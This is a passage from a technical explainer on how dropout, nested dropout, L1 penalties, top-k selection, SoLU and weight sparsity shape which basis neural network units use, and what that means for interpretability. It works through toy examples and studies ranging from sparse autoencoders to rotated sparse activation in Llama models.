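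If the target is diag(2, 2), the penalty is 4 + 4 = 8 with one unit per feature and stays 8 after any rotation, so dropout does not privilege a basis.

The even split between incoming and outgoing weights matters. A network with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and outgoing weights (3, 0) and (0, 1) also computes diag(3, 1) and has a penalty of 10. But rotating it by 45 degrees gives two units that each have an incoming squared length of 1 and an outgoing squared length of 5, so the penalty is still 10. Rescaling a unit doesn't change the penalty but changes which networks a rotation can reach.

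### The equalisation theorem

*On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) derives this penalty and proves that every network that minimises the loss is equalised, meaning that the product ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖ is the same for all hidden units. In the rotated network above, this product is 2 for both units.

The theorem assumes one hidden layer without activation functions, squared error, a target that is an exact linear function of the input, and uncorrelated input coordinates of equal size. It applies to the loss averaged over all possible inputs, not over a finite training set. For autoencoders that use the same weights to encode and decode, Mianjy and colleagues proved that even local minima are equalised, however low the dropout rate. In their simulations with 20 or 80 hidden units, the products quickly became equal.

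Equalisation fixes only a small part of the basis in a wide layer. With two units, a rotation has one angle, and equalising the units generally determines it up to reorderings and sign flips. With a thousand units, a rotation has 499,500 angles, and equalisation imposes only 999 conditions on them. Many different rotations therefore have the same lowest penalty, and a given unit need not represent the same thing in all of them.

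A network can also reduce the penalty by computing the target less accurately. For the target diag(3, 1), a network that minimises the whole loss at a dropout rate of 0.1 computes diag(2.8, 0.8). At a rate of 0.5, the best network computes diag(2, 0), so both units carry the first feature and neither carries the second. Mianjy and colleagues prove the general rule, which in this example subtracts the same amount from every gain and sets to zero any gain that would become negative. Dropout can therefore make a network represent strong features redundantly and lose weak ones.

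### Nested dropout puts the units in order

*Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (Rippel, Gelbart and Adams, 2014) changed the masks so that units no longer drop out independently. Nested dropout chooses a random cut-off, keeps the units before it and drops the rest. The first unit is always present, and the last is present only when no unit drops out.

Suppose a linear autoencoder with two hidden units reconstructs data with a variance of 9 along one direction and 1 along the perpendicular direction. With both units, it can reconstruct the data perfectly in any basis. With only the first unit, it loses a variance of 1 if that unit stores the first direction, but 5 if it stores a direction 45 degrees away. Nested dropout thus favours the direction of greatest variance for the first unit, whereas ordinary dropout favours an even mixture of the two directions in each unit.

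An ordinary linear autoencoder allows any invertible change of basis in its hidden layer. Rippel and colleagues proved that nested dropout greatly restricts this freedom without making the best reconstruction worse. If the decoder's weight vectors must also have length 1 and be at right angles, the only solution is principal component analysis, which orders the directions of the data from greatest variance to least. When the variances are all different, only the signs of the units remain free, so nested dropout rules out even the reorderings that ordinary dropout allows.

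Rippel and colleagues also trained deep autoencoders on small images. In a network with 100 hidden units, later units picked out finer detail but were hard to train, because the random cut-off fell beyond unit 50 only about 0.5% of the time. The researchers therefore fixed each unit once it had converged and moved on to the next.

Ordered units are useful for compression because truncating the code at any length keeps its most important part. *Ordering Dimensions with Nested Dropout Normalizing Flows* (2020) applies the method to normalising flows, which are generative models made of invertible steps. But a unit's place in the order doesn't determine whether a person can interpret it, since a high-variance direction can combine several features.

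### Hidden units with activation functions

Part of the calculation still holds when the hidden units have an activation function. If aᵢ is the unit's activation, the penalty for a single hidden layer with a linear output is

λ Σ ‖uᵢ‖² × (average of aᵢ²)

But with a ReLU, the next matrix can't undo a rotation of the hidden units, so rotating them to reduce the penalty would generally increase the error.

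A ReLU network can still contain copies of a unit, with the outgoing weight divided among them. Suppose a network with four hidden units must compute (3·ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂)). With two copies for each feature, the outgoing weights are 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and their squares add up to 5. With three copies for the first feature and one for the second, all four weights are 1 and their squares add up to 4, so this arrangement has the lower penalty. The units contribute equally, as in the linear theorem, but each still responds to only one input, so redundancy can leave units readable.

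Deeper networks are harder to analyse because the random factors of different layers multiply. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2017) shows that the dropout penalty in ReLU networks can grow exponentially with depth, while the weight decay penalty grows roughly linearly. On some simple data sets where the output is just the sum of the inputs, dropout produces negative weights. The paper presents this as evidence against the common explanation that dropout keeps units from depending on each other.

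### Toy models of superposition with dropout

The toy models of Elhage and colleagues can show whether dropout aligns features with coordinates. In the simplest version, a matrix W compresses the features into a smaller hidden layer h, and the network reconstructs them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The hidden layer has no activation function, so without dropout, rotating W doesn't change the output.

The LessWrong forum post *Dropout can create a privileged basis in the ReLU output model* reports training many such networks and recording the direction of the feature with the largest weights in each. Without dropout, these directions were spread evenly around the circle in networks with two hidden units. Low dropout rates shifted them away from the coordinate axes, while rates above about 50% aligned them with the axes. The effect was clear when each feature was active 20% of the time, but weak or absent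 when features were usually active.

The linear theory partly explains this. One example has two equally important features, weight vectors of length 1, no bias and a dropout rate of 1/2. If each feature has its own neuron, an active feature with a value of 1 comes out as 2 or 0, so the squared error is 1 either way. If the features lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the active feature comes out as 2, 1, 1 or 0, so its average squared error is 1/2. But when only one neuron survives, the inactive feature also appears, with a value of 1 or −1, and this interference adds another 1/2 to the average.

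The two arrangements therefore have the same error in a linear network, as they did for diag(2, 2). A ReLU on the output removes the −1 and lowers the mixed network's error to 3/4, so mixing does better. But if the two neurons store four features in opposite pairs, some inactive feature always comes out as 1 when dropout leaves only one neuron, and the errors are equal again. This calculation might explain why features avoid the axes at low dropout rates, but not why they align with the axes at high rates.

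*Superposition and dropout*, another LessWrong post, describes a similar experiment with a dropout rate of 0.4. Without dropout, a network with two neurons stored five sparse features in a pentagon. With dropout, it stored at most four, in opposite pairs along the two axes. Dropout also reduced superposition in larger networks with 20 features and five neurons when the features were sparse. It made the reconstructions worse, but this alone can't account for the difference, because a network without dropout still had much more superposition when its training stopped at the same level of performance.

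The post suggests that spreading a feature over more neurons makes dropout more likely to disturb it. At a dropout rate of 0.4, a feature on one neuron is undisturbed 60% of the time, and a feature on two neurons only 36% of the time. This is correct, but spreading the feature over two neurons also lowers the probability of losing it entirely, from 40% to 16%. The first effect favours concentrating a feature and the second favours spreading it, so the probability of disturbance alone can't predict which arrangement training will produce.

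### Fewer features in trained networks

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured the effect of dropout in small networks that had to compute several parity tasks. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activations into features and calculated each feature's share of the total activation, pᵢ. The number of effective features is then

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

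For example, three features with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 count as about 2.8 features. More dropout always reduced the number of effective features, by up to 50%, and also lowered accuracy. The loss of features was sharpest in narrow networks.

Bereska and colleagues suggest that each feature occupies several neurons to survive the masks, which leaves room for fewer features. This agrees with the linear example, where a high dropout rate led both units to represent the stronger feature. They describe the finding as preliminary. Their measure can't show whether neurons became easier to interpret, because rotating the activations along with the autoencoder's weights leaves the number of effective features unchanged.

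### Removing units from trained networks

Dropout should make a network less dependent on any single unit. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) measured this dependence by setting more and more units of trained image classifiers to zero. Networks trained on random labels, which a network can only memorise, lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the correct labels of CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images also withstood the removals better than the five that did worst.

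Morcos and colleagues then trained networks on handwritten digits with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Removing units hardly affected accuracy on the training images until the share removed reached the dropout rate used in training. They had predicted this, reasoning that a network with enough capacity could store just enough copies to survive that rate. When a larger share was removed, networks trained on random labels lost accuracy quickly. Those trained on correct labels held up much better, and about equally well at all three dropout rates.

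The results from Morcos and colleagues don't show that networks rely on the stored axes in particular. When they added Gaussian noise to all the units, networks trained on random labels were again more sensitive. The noise moved activations in directions that mixed many coordinates, although it wasn't perfectly isotropic because they scaled it to each unit's variance.

Robustness makes ablation harder to interpret. If three units carry copies of a feature, removing one may have little effect even when the network relies heavily on the three together. Similarly, classifiers did almost as well without the sentiment unit in Radford's LSTM. Testing for redundancy therefore requires removing units both one at a time and in groups that carry the same information.

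### Robust units and readable units

The table shows why the effect of losing a unit doesn't determine whether a person can read it.

| How the layer stores features | Effect of losing one unit | Can a person read single units? |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per feature | One feature disappears | Yes, if the feature is readable |
| Several copies of each single-feature unit | Small | Yes, if the feature is readable |
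| Every unit mixes features, without spare capacity | Several features suffer | Usually not |
| Every unit mixes features, with spare capacity | Small | Usually not |

Morcos and colleagues measured how these properties relate in practice. They defined a unit's class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. In the networks trained on digits, selectivity had a correlation of only 0.095 with the damage from removing the unit. In those trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers.

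A selective unit can therefore be unimportant on its own, perhaps because other units carry the same information. But class selectivity is a narrow measure of readability. A unit that detects fur scores low because it responds to many kinds of animal, even though a person could easily describe it. Morcos and colleagues say they did not measure selectivity for such features.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that dropping out half the channels in the last convolutional layer of an image classifier at each training step made single channels carry less information about particular classes. Fewer channels also lined up with interpretable directions. BatchNorm had a similar effect.

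This seems to contradict the toy models, in which heavy dropout aligned features with neurons. The difference may be that the toy models had no activation function on the hidden layer, so their features pointed in arbitrary directions before dropout was added. Convolutional layers usually have a ReLU, which already aligns some features with channels, and dropout could disturb that alignment. Another possible reason is that the toy models could discard weak features, while the image classifier may have needed more of them. No experiment described here distinguishes between these explanations.

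*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) gives a reason to expect mixed units under dropout. If a code has no redundancy, each dropout layer destroys more of the information. At a dropout rate of 0.1, ten layers would leave about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the original capacity. A redundant code can restore the lost information after each layer and keep about 90% of the capacity. The paper shows that a code with polysemantic neurons can do this. Copies of single-feature units can also restore a lost value, as in the ReLU example, but they may require more units. Whether dropout produces copies or mixtures could therefore depend on how many spare units the layer has.

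### Dropout in large language models

These results apply only indirectly to recent large language models. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) reports that BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used a dropout rate of 0.1, while no dropout is reported for newer open models such as LLaMA. Dropout is mainly used to prevent overfitting, which is rare when a model is trained on each text only once.

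One study trained BERT and two Pythia models, the larger with 1.4 billion parameters, with and without dropout. The models trained without dropout predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was also worse than leaving it out.

Liu and colleagues also tried to change facts stored in the BERT models. MEND, an editing method that changes the weights, succeeded more often on models trained without dropout. A second method, which changes the models' internal representations, worked about equally well with or without dropout. They suggest that dropout made the models store several independent copies of each fact, so changing one was not enough. This fits the theory, but they did not look for the copies directly.

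Dropout therefore probably doesn't explain outlier channels or readable neurons in large models trained without it. It may matter more for GPT-2 and BERT. If dropout led these models to store the same information in several units, removing one unit could make the information it carries look less important than it is.

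## Top-k, winner-take-all and L1 penalties

Top-k selection keeps the k largest coordinates of a vector and sets the rest to zero, as a router does with its experts' scores. An L1 penalty has a similar effect through training, because it adds the sum of the coordinates' absolute values to the loss. Both favour concentrating activity in a few units, whereas dropout, which sets coordinates to zero at random, can favour spreading a feature over several. Researchers have used top-k and L1 to find readable directions in trained networks and to train networks whose own units are readable.

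### Why L1 and top-k choose a basis and L2 does not

The L2 norm of a vector is its length, and the L1 norm is the sum of its coordinates' absolute values. Both are 1 for the vector (1, 0). Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which still has an L2 norm of 1 but has an L1 norm of 1.41. An L2 penalty on the activations is therefore the same in every rotated basis, while an L1 penalty, for a vector of a given length, is lowest when the vector lies along an axis. Top-k selection also depends on the axes. Keeping only the largest coordinate of (1, 0) loses nothing, but keeping only one coordinate of (0.71, 0.71) loses half of the squared length.

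The only changes of basis that preserve the L1 norm of every vector are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs. Suppose a change of basis preserves the norm and sends two of the unit basis vectors to u and v. Then u and v must each have an L1 norm of 1, and u + v and u − v must each have a norm of 2. No coordinate can be non-zero in both u and v, because its two entries would at least partly cancel in either the sum or the difference. This holds for every pair of basis vectors, so in a space with n axes, the n new vectors share no non-zero coordinates, and each has exactly one.

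Top-k selection by absolute value commutes with signed permutations and with rescaling all the coordinates by the same factor, but not with rescaling them separately. With k = 1, it keeps the first coordinate of (3, 2). Doubling the second coordinate gives (3, 4), and it then keeps the second.

Like dropout, an L1 penalty acts only during training and doesn't restrict the finished network. Top-k selection usually stays in place after training, in which case it also privileges the basis in the architectural sense.

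### When the chosen axes match the features

The axes with the lowest penalty aren't always the features. Suppose a layer stores two features of strength 1 in perpendicular directions. Each is present in a share p of the inputs, and both are present together in a share q. If each feature has its own coordinate, the average L1 norm is 2p. After a rotation by 45 degrees, an input with one feature has a norm of 1.41, and so does an input with both, because (1, 1) becomes (0, 1.41). The average is then

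1.41(2p − q)

The rotated basis has a lower average penalty than the 2p for separate coordinates if q is more than about 0.59p, which means that when one feature is present, the other is also present more than 59% of the time. For independent features, q = p², so separate coordinates have the lower penalty as long as each feature is present in fewer than 59% of inputs. At p = 0.1, for example, the averages are 0.20 for separate coordinates and 0.27 for the rotated basis. If the two features always occur together at the same p, the average for the rotated basis is 0.14, so representing the pair with a single unit gives the lower penalty.

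The features therefore have to be sparse and not too strongly correlated, and the layer needs enough coordinates for each feature to have its own. Without sparsity, the penalty may not favor any particular basis. For example, if both features took independent Gaussian values with the same variance on every input, rotating the data would change neither its distribution nor its average L1 norm.

### Escaping an L1 penalty by shrinking the activations

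A network can reduce an L1 penalty on its activations without changing its basis. It can divide a layer's activations by 100 and multiply the next layer's weights by 100, which leaves the output unchanged but makes the penalty 100 times smaller. The difference in penalty between the aligned vector (1, 0) and a copy rotated by 45° also falls, from 0.41 to 0.0041. If nothing limits the next layer's weights, the network can keep shrinking the activations until the penalty hardly affects which basis it learns.

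One remedy is to fix the length of each unit's outgoing weight vector at 1. Another is to multiply each unit's activation by the length of its outgoing weights before adding up the penalty:

Σ |hᵢ| ‖wᵢ‖

Shrinking hᵢ and enlarging wᵢ by the same factor leaves this sum unchanged. Ordinary weight decay penalizes large outgoing weights, so it keeps hᵢ from shrinking without limit.

Even with fixed lengths, an L1 penalty makes activations too small. If a unit should have the value 1 and the training loss is (1 − h)² + λh, the best value is 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 when λ = 0.2. Top-k selection has neither problem, because it removes small coordinates without penalizing the size of those it keeps. According to *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), top-k selection also gives more precise control over the number of active units.

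### Selecting units in an autoencoder

An autoencoder encodes its input in a hidden layer and then reconstructs the input from that layer. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduces one whose only nonlinear operation is top-k selection. For each input x, the autoencoder computes z = Wᵀx + b, keeps the k largest entries of z, sets the rest to zero, and multiplies the result by W to reconstruct x. Training backpropagates the error only through those k units.

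Without the selection and the biases, the network would compute WWᵀx, which doesn't change when the hidden units rotate, as in the toy experts of Chaudhari and colleagues. Apart from the biases, the selection is the only part of the architecture that privileges a hidden basis.

Makhzani and Frey also proved a condition under which the selected units are the ones that actually produced the input. Let each unit's weight vector have length 1, and let the input be a sum of k of these vectors with strengths between z_min and z_max. If μ is the largest overlap (absolute dot product) between any two weight vectors, interference can change a unit's score by at most kμz_max. An active unit therefore scores at least z_min − kμz_max, and an inactive one at most kμz_max. The selection is correct if

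kμ ≤ z_min/(2z_max)

With two active units of equal strength, the overlap can be up to 0.25, so the vectors must be at least 76 degrees apart. With 15 such units, they must be at least 88 degrees apart. This condition describes the worst case, so selection can also succeed when the vectors overlap more. The paper argues that a trained autoencoder with low error must have learned vectors with little overlap. But low error shows only that the selected units can rebuild the input, not that they correspond to its underlying features.

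The features also depended on k. On handwritten digits, k = 100 gave small local marks, k = 40 gave longer strokes, and k = 10 gave features too global to divide a digit into parts. No value of k gave a feature size determined by the data alone.

Small values of k also produced dead units, which are never selected and so never learn. Early in training, a few units are selected for whole groups of images, and each selection strengthens them further. Makhzani and Frey avoided dead units by starting with k = 100 and lowering it to 15 over the first half of training.

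Makhzani and Frey (2014) tried another remedy in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*. They compared each unit's activations across a batch of inputs and kept only that unit's largest few per cent. The table shows the difference, using invented activations for two units and three inputs.

| Input | Unit A | Unit B | Largest unit for each input | Largest input for each unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | A | None |
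| 2 | 4 | 2 | A | None |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | A | A and B |

B stays dead if we select one unit per input. Selecting one input for each unit instead trains both units, though some inputs in a batch may then have no active units. Selecting by unit also allows each unit to be rescaled by its own positive factor, because doubling all of B's activations doesn't change which one is largest, but it still rules out rotations.

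In both papers, selection produced hidden units that were useful for recognising digits. A linear classifier had an error rate of 1.35% with k-sparse features, 1.20% with winner-take-all features and 1.60% with features from an autoencoder trained with dropout. In a convolutional autoencoder, dropout on half the hidden units produced 16 copies of the input pixels, which are redundant enough to survive dropout but capture no structure in the image. These tests measure how useful the units are, but do not show whether they are readable.

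### Sparse autoencoders on a frozen model

Researchers now use the same idea to study language models that they have already trained. They freeze the model, collect activation vectors from one of its layers, and train a separate autoencoder on them. Its hidden layer is usually much wider than the layer under study. In a common top-k version, which *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) sets out, the two steps are

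z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Training minimises the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂. The L1 version replaces top-k with a ReLU and adds a penalty on the L1 norm of z. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's activation space, and the matching entry of z measures how strongly that direction is present.

If each activation is a sum of a few feature directions from a large set, one can look for that set by training a network to reconstruct each activation from only a few directions. This method relies on the features being sparse, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also treats as a condition for superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer. Anthropic's summary of the paper reports that they decomposed a layer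 of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

A sparse autoencoder has a privileged basis in its own hidden layer, but it does not privilege the coordinates of the frozen model. If we rotate the model's activations by R, we can replace W_enc with W_encR⁻¹, W_dec with RW_dec and b with Rb without changing the hidden values z, the reconstruction error or the lengths of the decoder's columns. The autoencoder could therefore represent the same readable features in a rotated copy of the model. To test whether these features line up with the model's coordinate axes, we have to compare the columns of W_dec with those axes.

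### Splitting, absorption and lost variation

The features that a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its size. With only one unit available for animals, it might learn a general animal feature. With more units, it can reconstruct dogs and cats more accurately by giving each its own unit, which is called feature splitting. The set of learned directions, called a dictionary, may be readable in both cases, so readability isn't enough to determine which dictionary is right.

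The L1 penalty can also cause a related problem, feature absorption. Let a be the direction for "animal" and b the perpendicular direction that distinguishes dogs from other animals. A dog then produces a + b. If the autoencoder has one unit for a and one for b, a dog activates both, with an L1 norm of 2. If it has one unit for a and another for (a + b)/√2, a dog activates only the second, with a norm of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every animal exactly, so the penalty favours the second, whose animal unit is inactive for dogs. That unit would look like an animal detector but miss a common animal. Top-k selection favours the same arrangement because representing a dog with one unit instead of two leaves room for another unit among the k.

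Retraining from a different random start can change the dictionary too, as Young found with autoencoders for recurrent memories.

Sparsity can also discard part of what the model represents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simple case in which activations during reasoning have one stable component and random variation spread over many other directions. Suppose the stable component is 1 and each of 100 other directions has a random value of typical size 0.1. The variation then has about as much total energy as the stable component. Keeping only the largest coordinate removes all of this variation, and an L1 penalty can remove most of it. The resulting unit might respond to a steady cue that accompanies reasoning but not to the differences between one piece of reasoning and another.

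### SoLU

Instead of adding a sparse basis afterwards, one can encourage the model's own neurons to be sparse. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in a transformer's MLPs with SoLU, for which *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* gives the formula

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

The softmax in SoLU makes large coordinates suppress smaller ones, so SoLU is a soft form of top-k selection. It barely changes (4, 0), which becomes (3.93, 0). Rotating the same vector by 45 degrees gives (2.83, 2.83), which SoLU halves to (1.41, 1.41).

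According to Anthropic's summary of *Softmax Linear Units*, many more neurons seemed to respond to a property a person could describe, with little or no loss in performance. The raters did not know which model each neuron came from, but they inspected each one only quickly, which can make a neuron look more specific than it is.

Elhage and colleagues also suspected that many features essential to the model's predictions remained spread across neurons. SoLU weakens such mixtures but doesn't delete them. A normalisation after SoLU can scale (1.41, 1.41) back up to its old length, so later layers can still use the mixture. Someone who examined only the strongest neurons would miss the mixture and could wrongly conclude that they understood the whole layer.

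### Transformers with few connections

Limiting the number of non-zero weights also privileges a basis, because most rotations of a sparse network make it dense. For example, suppose a neuron reads a single channel of the residual stream, with weights (1, 0). If we rotate the stream by 45 degrees, the neuron needs the weights (0.71, 0.71), so it has two connections instead of one.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code under such a limit. After each optimiser step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also applied top-k selection to the activations, keeping a quarter of them at each point.

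They chose RMSNorm over LayerNorm because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which would make a channel's zero nonzero. RMSNorm's gains can also be folded into the next matrix without adding connections, since a zero weight times a gain is still zero. Folding in LayerNorm's mean subtraction would fill the matrices with nonzero entries.

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with every unit outside the circuit held at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

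The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the detector to find the mark and copies the other neuron's value to the end of the string. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so this task uses only some of what they do.

Gao and colleagues tested a prediction based on a circuit for nested lists. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text and stores the result in one residual channel. The average should therefore fall as a list grows longer, and the model should start closing nested lists with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting the model's behavior on new inputs is stronger evidence for the explanation than a plausible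 description of a channel.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of a given size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making it larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant improves both, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to scale past tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They found that a little top-k selection on the activations helps, but too much worsens the trade-off between ability and circuit size. Their training left many dead neurons, even though they kept at least four non-zero weights in each neuron to prevent this.

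Some units were still polysemantic, particularly in circuits for harder tasks. Smaller circuits also aren't always simpler. When Gao and colleagues allowed each unit in a circuit only two values, models with more non-zero weights generally tolerated this restriction better, even though their circuits were larger. So a change that improves one measure of interpretability can worsen another.

They also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with learned maps between them. When they changed a sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The map can send a single channel to any direction in the dense model, not only to one of its stored coordinates.

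### Reading single weights

The weights in a small circuit might still do different things on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this on a model's ordinary training text. They removed one MLP weight at a time, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for recognising them.

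They scored each rule by removing the weight everywhere, then restoring it only where the rule applied. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010 and restoring it where the rule applies leaves a rise of 0.002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. They counted a weight as interpretable if it had a rule that applied to no more than half the text and recovered at least 75% of the effect, and if restoring the weight only on the remaining tokens recovered at most 25%. The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights that met these criteria on text the rule's author had not seen.

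| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model for Python code | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse model for simple stories | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense model for simple stories | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two story models give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparsity raised the share of reliably interpretable weights about sixfold. Yet more than four fifths of the non-zero weights in both sparse models failed the stricter test. Some have almost no measurable effect, but even among the weights with the largest effects, only about a quarter passed. A rule can also correctly identify when a weight matters without explaining what it contributes.

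### Rotating a trained transformer before selecting

Engineers also use top-k selection to make ordinary transformers faster, since a coordinate that is zero lets the computer skip a column of the next weight matrix. This gives an indirect test of the stored axes, because one can rotate the activations before selecting. In the formula

y = (WQ)·TopK(Qᵀx)

the rotation Q cancels if top-k keeps every coordinate. Once it discards some, the result depends on Q.

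*La RoSA* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) chose Q by principal component analysis of a layer's activations. It absorbed the rotation into the weights and added a small matrix between layers, as SliceGPT does, so that each layer could have its own rotation. It compared this with selecting along the stored axes and with using one rotation for all layers. The table gives perplexity, which was 6.13 for the full Llama-3 8B and 5.47 for the full Llama-2 7B.

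| Model | Share set to zero | Stored axes | One shared rotation | One rotation per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 25% | 6.29 | 6.35 | 6.23 |
| Llama-3 8B | 50% | 7.71 | 7.76 | 7.22 |
| Llama-3 8B | 60% | 9.39 | 9.43 | 8.57 |
| Llama-2 7B | 25% | 5.53 | 5.64 | 5.51 |
| Llama-2 7B | 50% | 6.02 | 6.03 | 5.87 |
| Llama-2 7B | 60% | 6.91 | 6.92 | 6.40 |

For top-k selection, a rotation fitted to each layer did better than the stored axes throughout. But the stored axes slightly outperformed a rotation fitted to the average of all layers, so they aren't obviously arbitrary. The outlier channels may explain this, since a few large values on the stored axes are easy to select. Comparing the stored axes with a random rotation would show how much their performance depends on those particular axes, but Liu and colleagues didn't report results for one.

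Only the inputs to each block could be rotated. The weights cannot absorb a rotation inside the gated MLP, because of its coordinate-by-coordinate product, or inside attention, because of how these models share keys and values between heads. Top-k selection inside the MLP and attention used the stored axes in every version, so the table may understate what a better basis could achieve.

A later method gives more mixed evidence. *TopK-Guided* (Agarwalla and Lin, 2026) starts from WINA, which rotates the residual stream and then ranks each coordinate by its size multiplied by the length of its outgoing weights. This product, which also appears in the repaired L1 penalty, keeps a coordinate with large weights from ranking low merely because it is small. The paper compares WINA with TEAL, which doesn't rotate and removes every coordinate below a fixed threshold. With 70% of the coordinates set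 to zero, WINA had lower perplexity than TEAL on Llama-2 7B (10.72 vs. 15.85) but higher perplexity on Llama-3 8B (27.78 vs. 24.09).

The two methods also select coordinates differently, so the results don't isolate the effect of the rotation. TEAL varies the number of coordinates it keeps from token to token, while WINA keeps a fixed number. When Agarwalla and Lin kept WINA's rotation but let the number vary slightly between tokens and more widely between blocks, perplexity on Llama-3 8B fell to 21.55. The number of coordinates kept for each token and block can therefore matter as much as the choice of axes.

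A rotation that suits top-k selection does not necessarily reveal features. Suppose two independent features are each present in 10% of inputs with strength 1 or −1, and lie along perpendicular directions. The activations then have the same variance in every direction, so principal component analysis does not favor the features' directions over any others. An L1 penalty does, because its average is 0.20 when the coordinate axes line up with the features and 0.27 when they are at 45 degrees to them.
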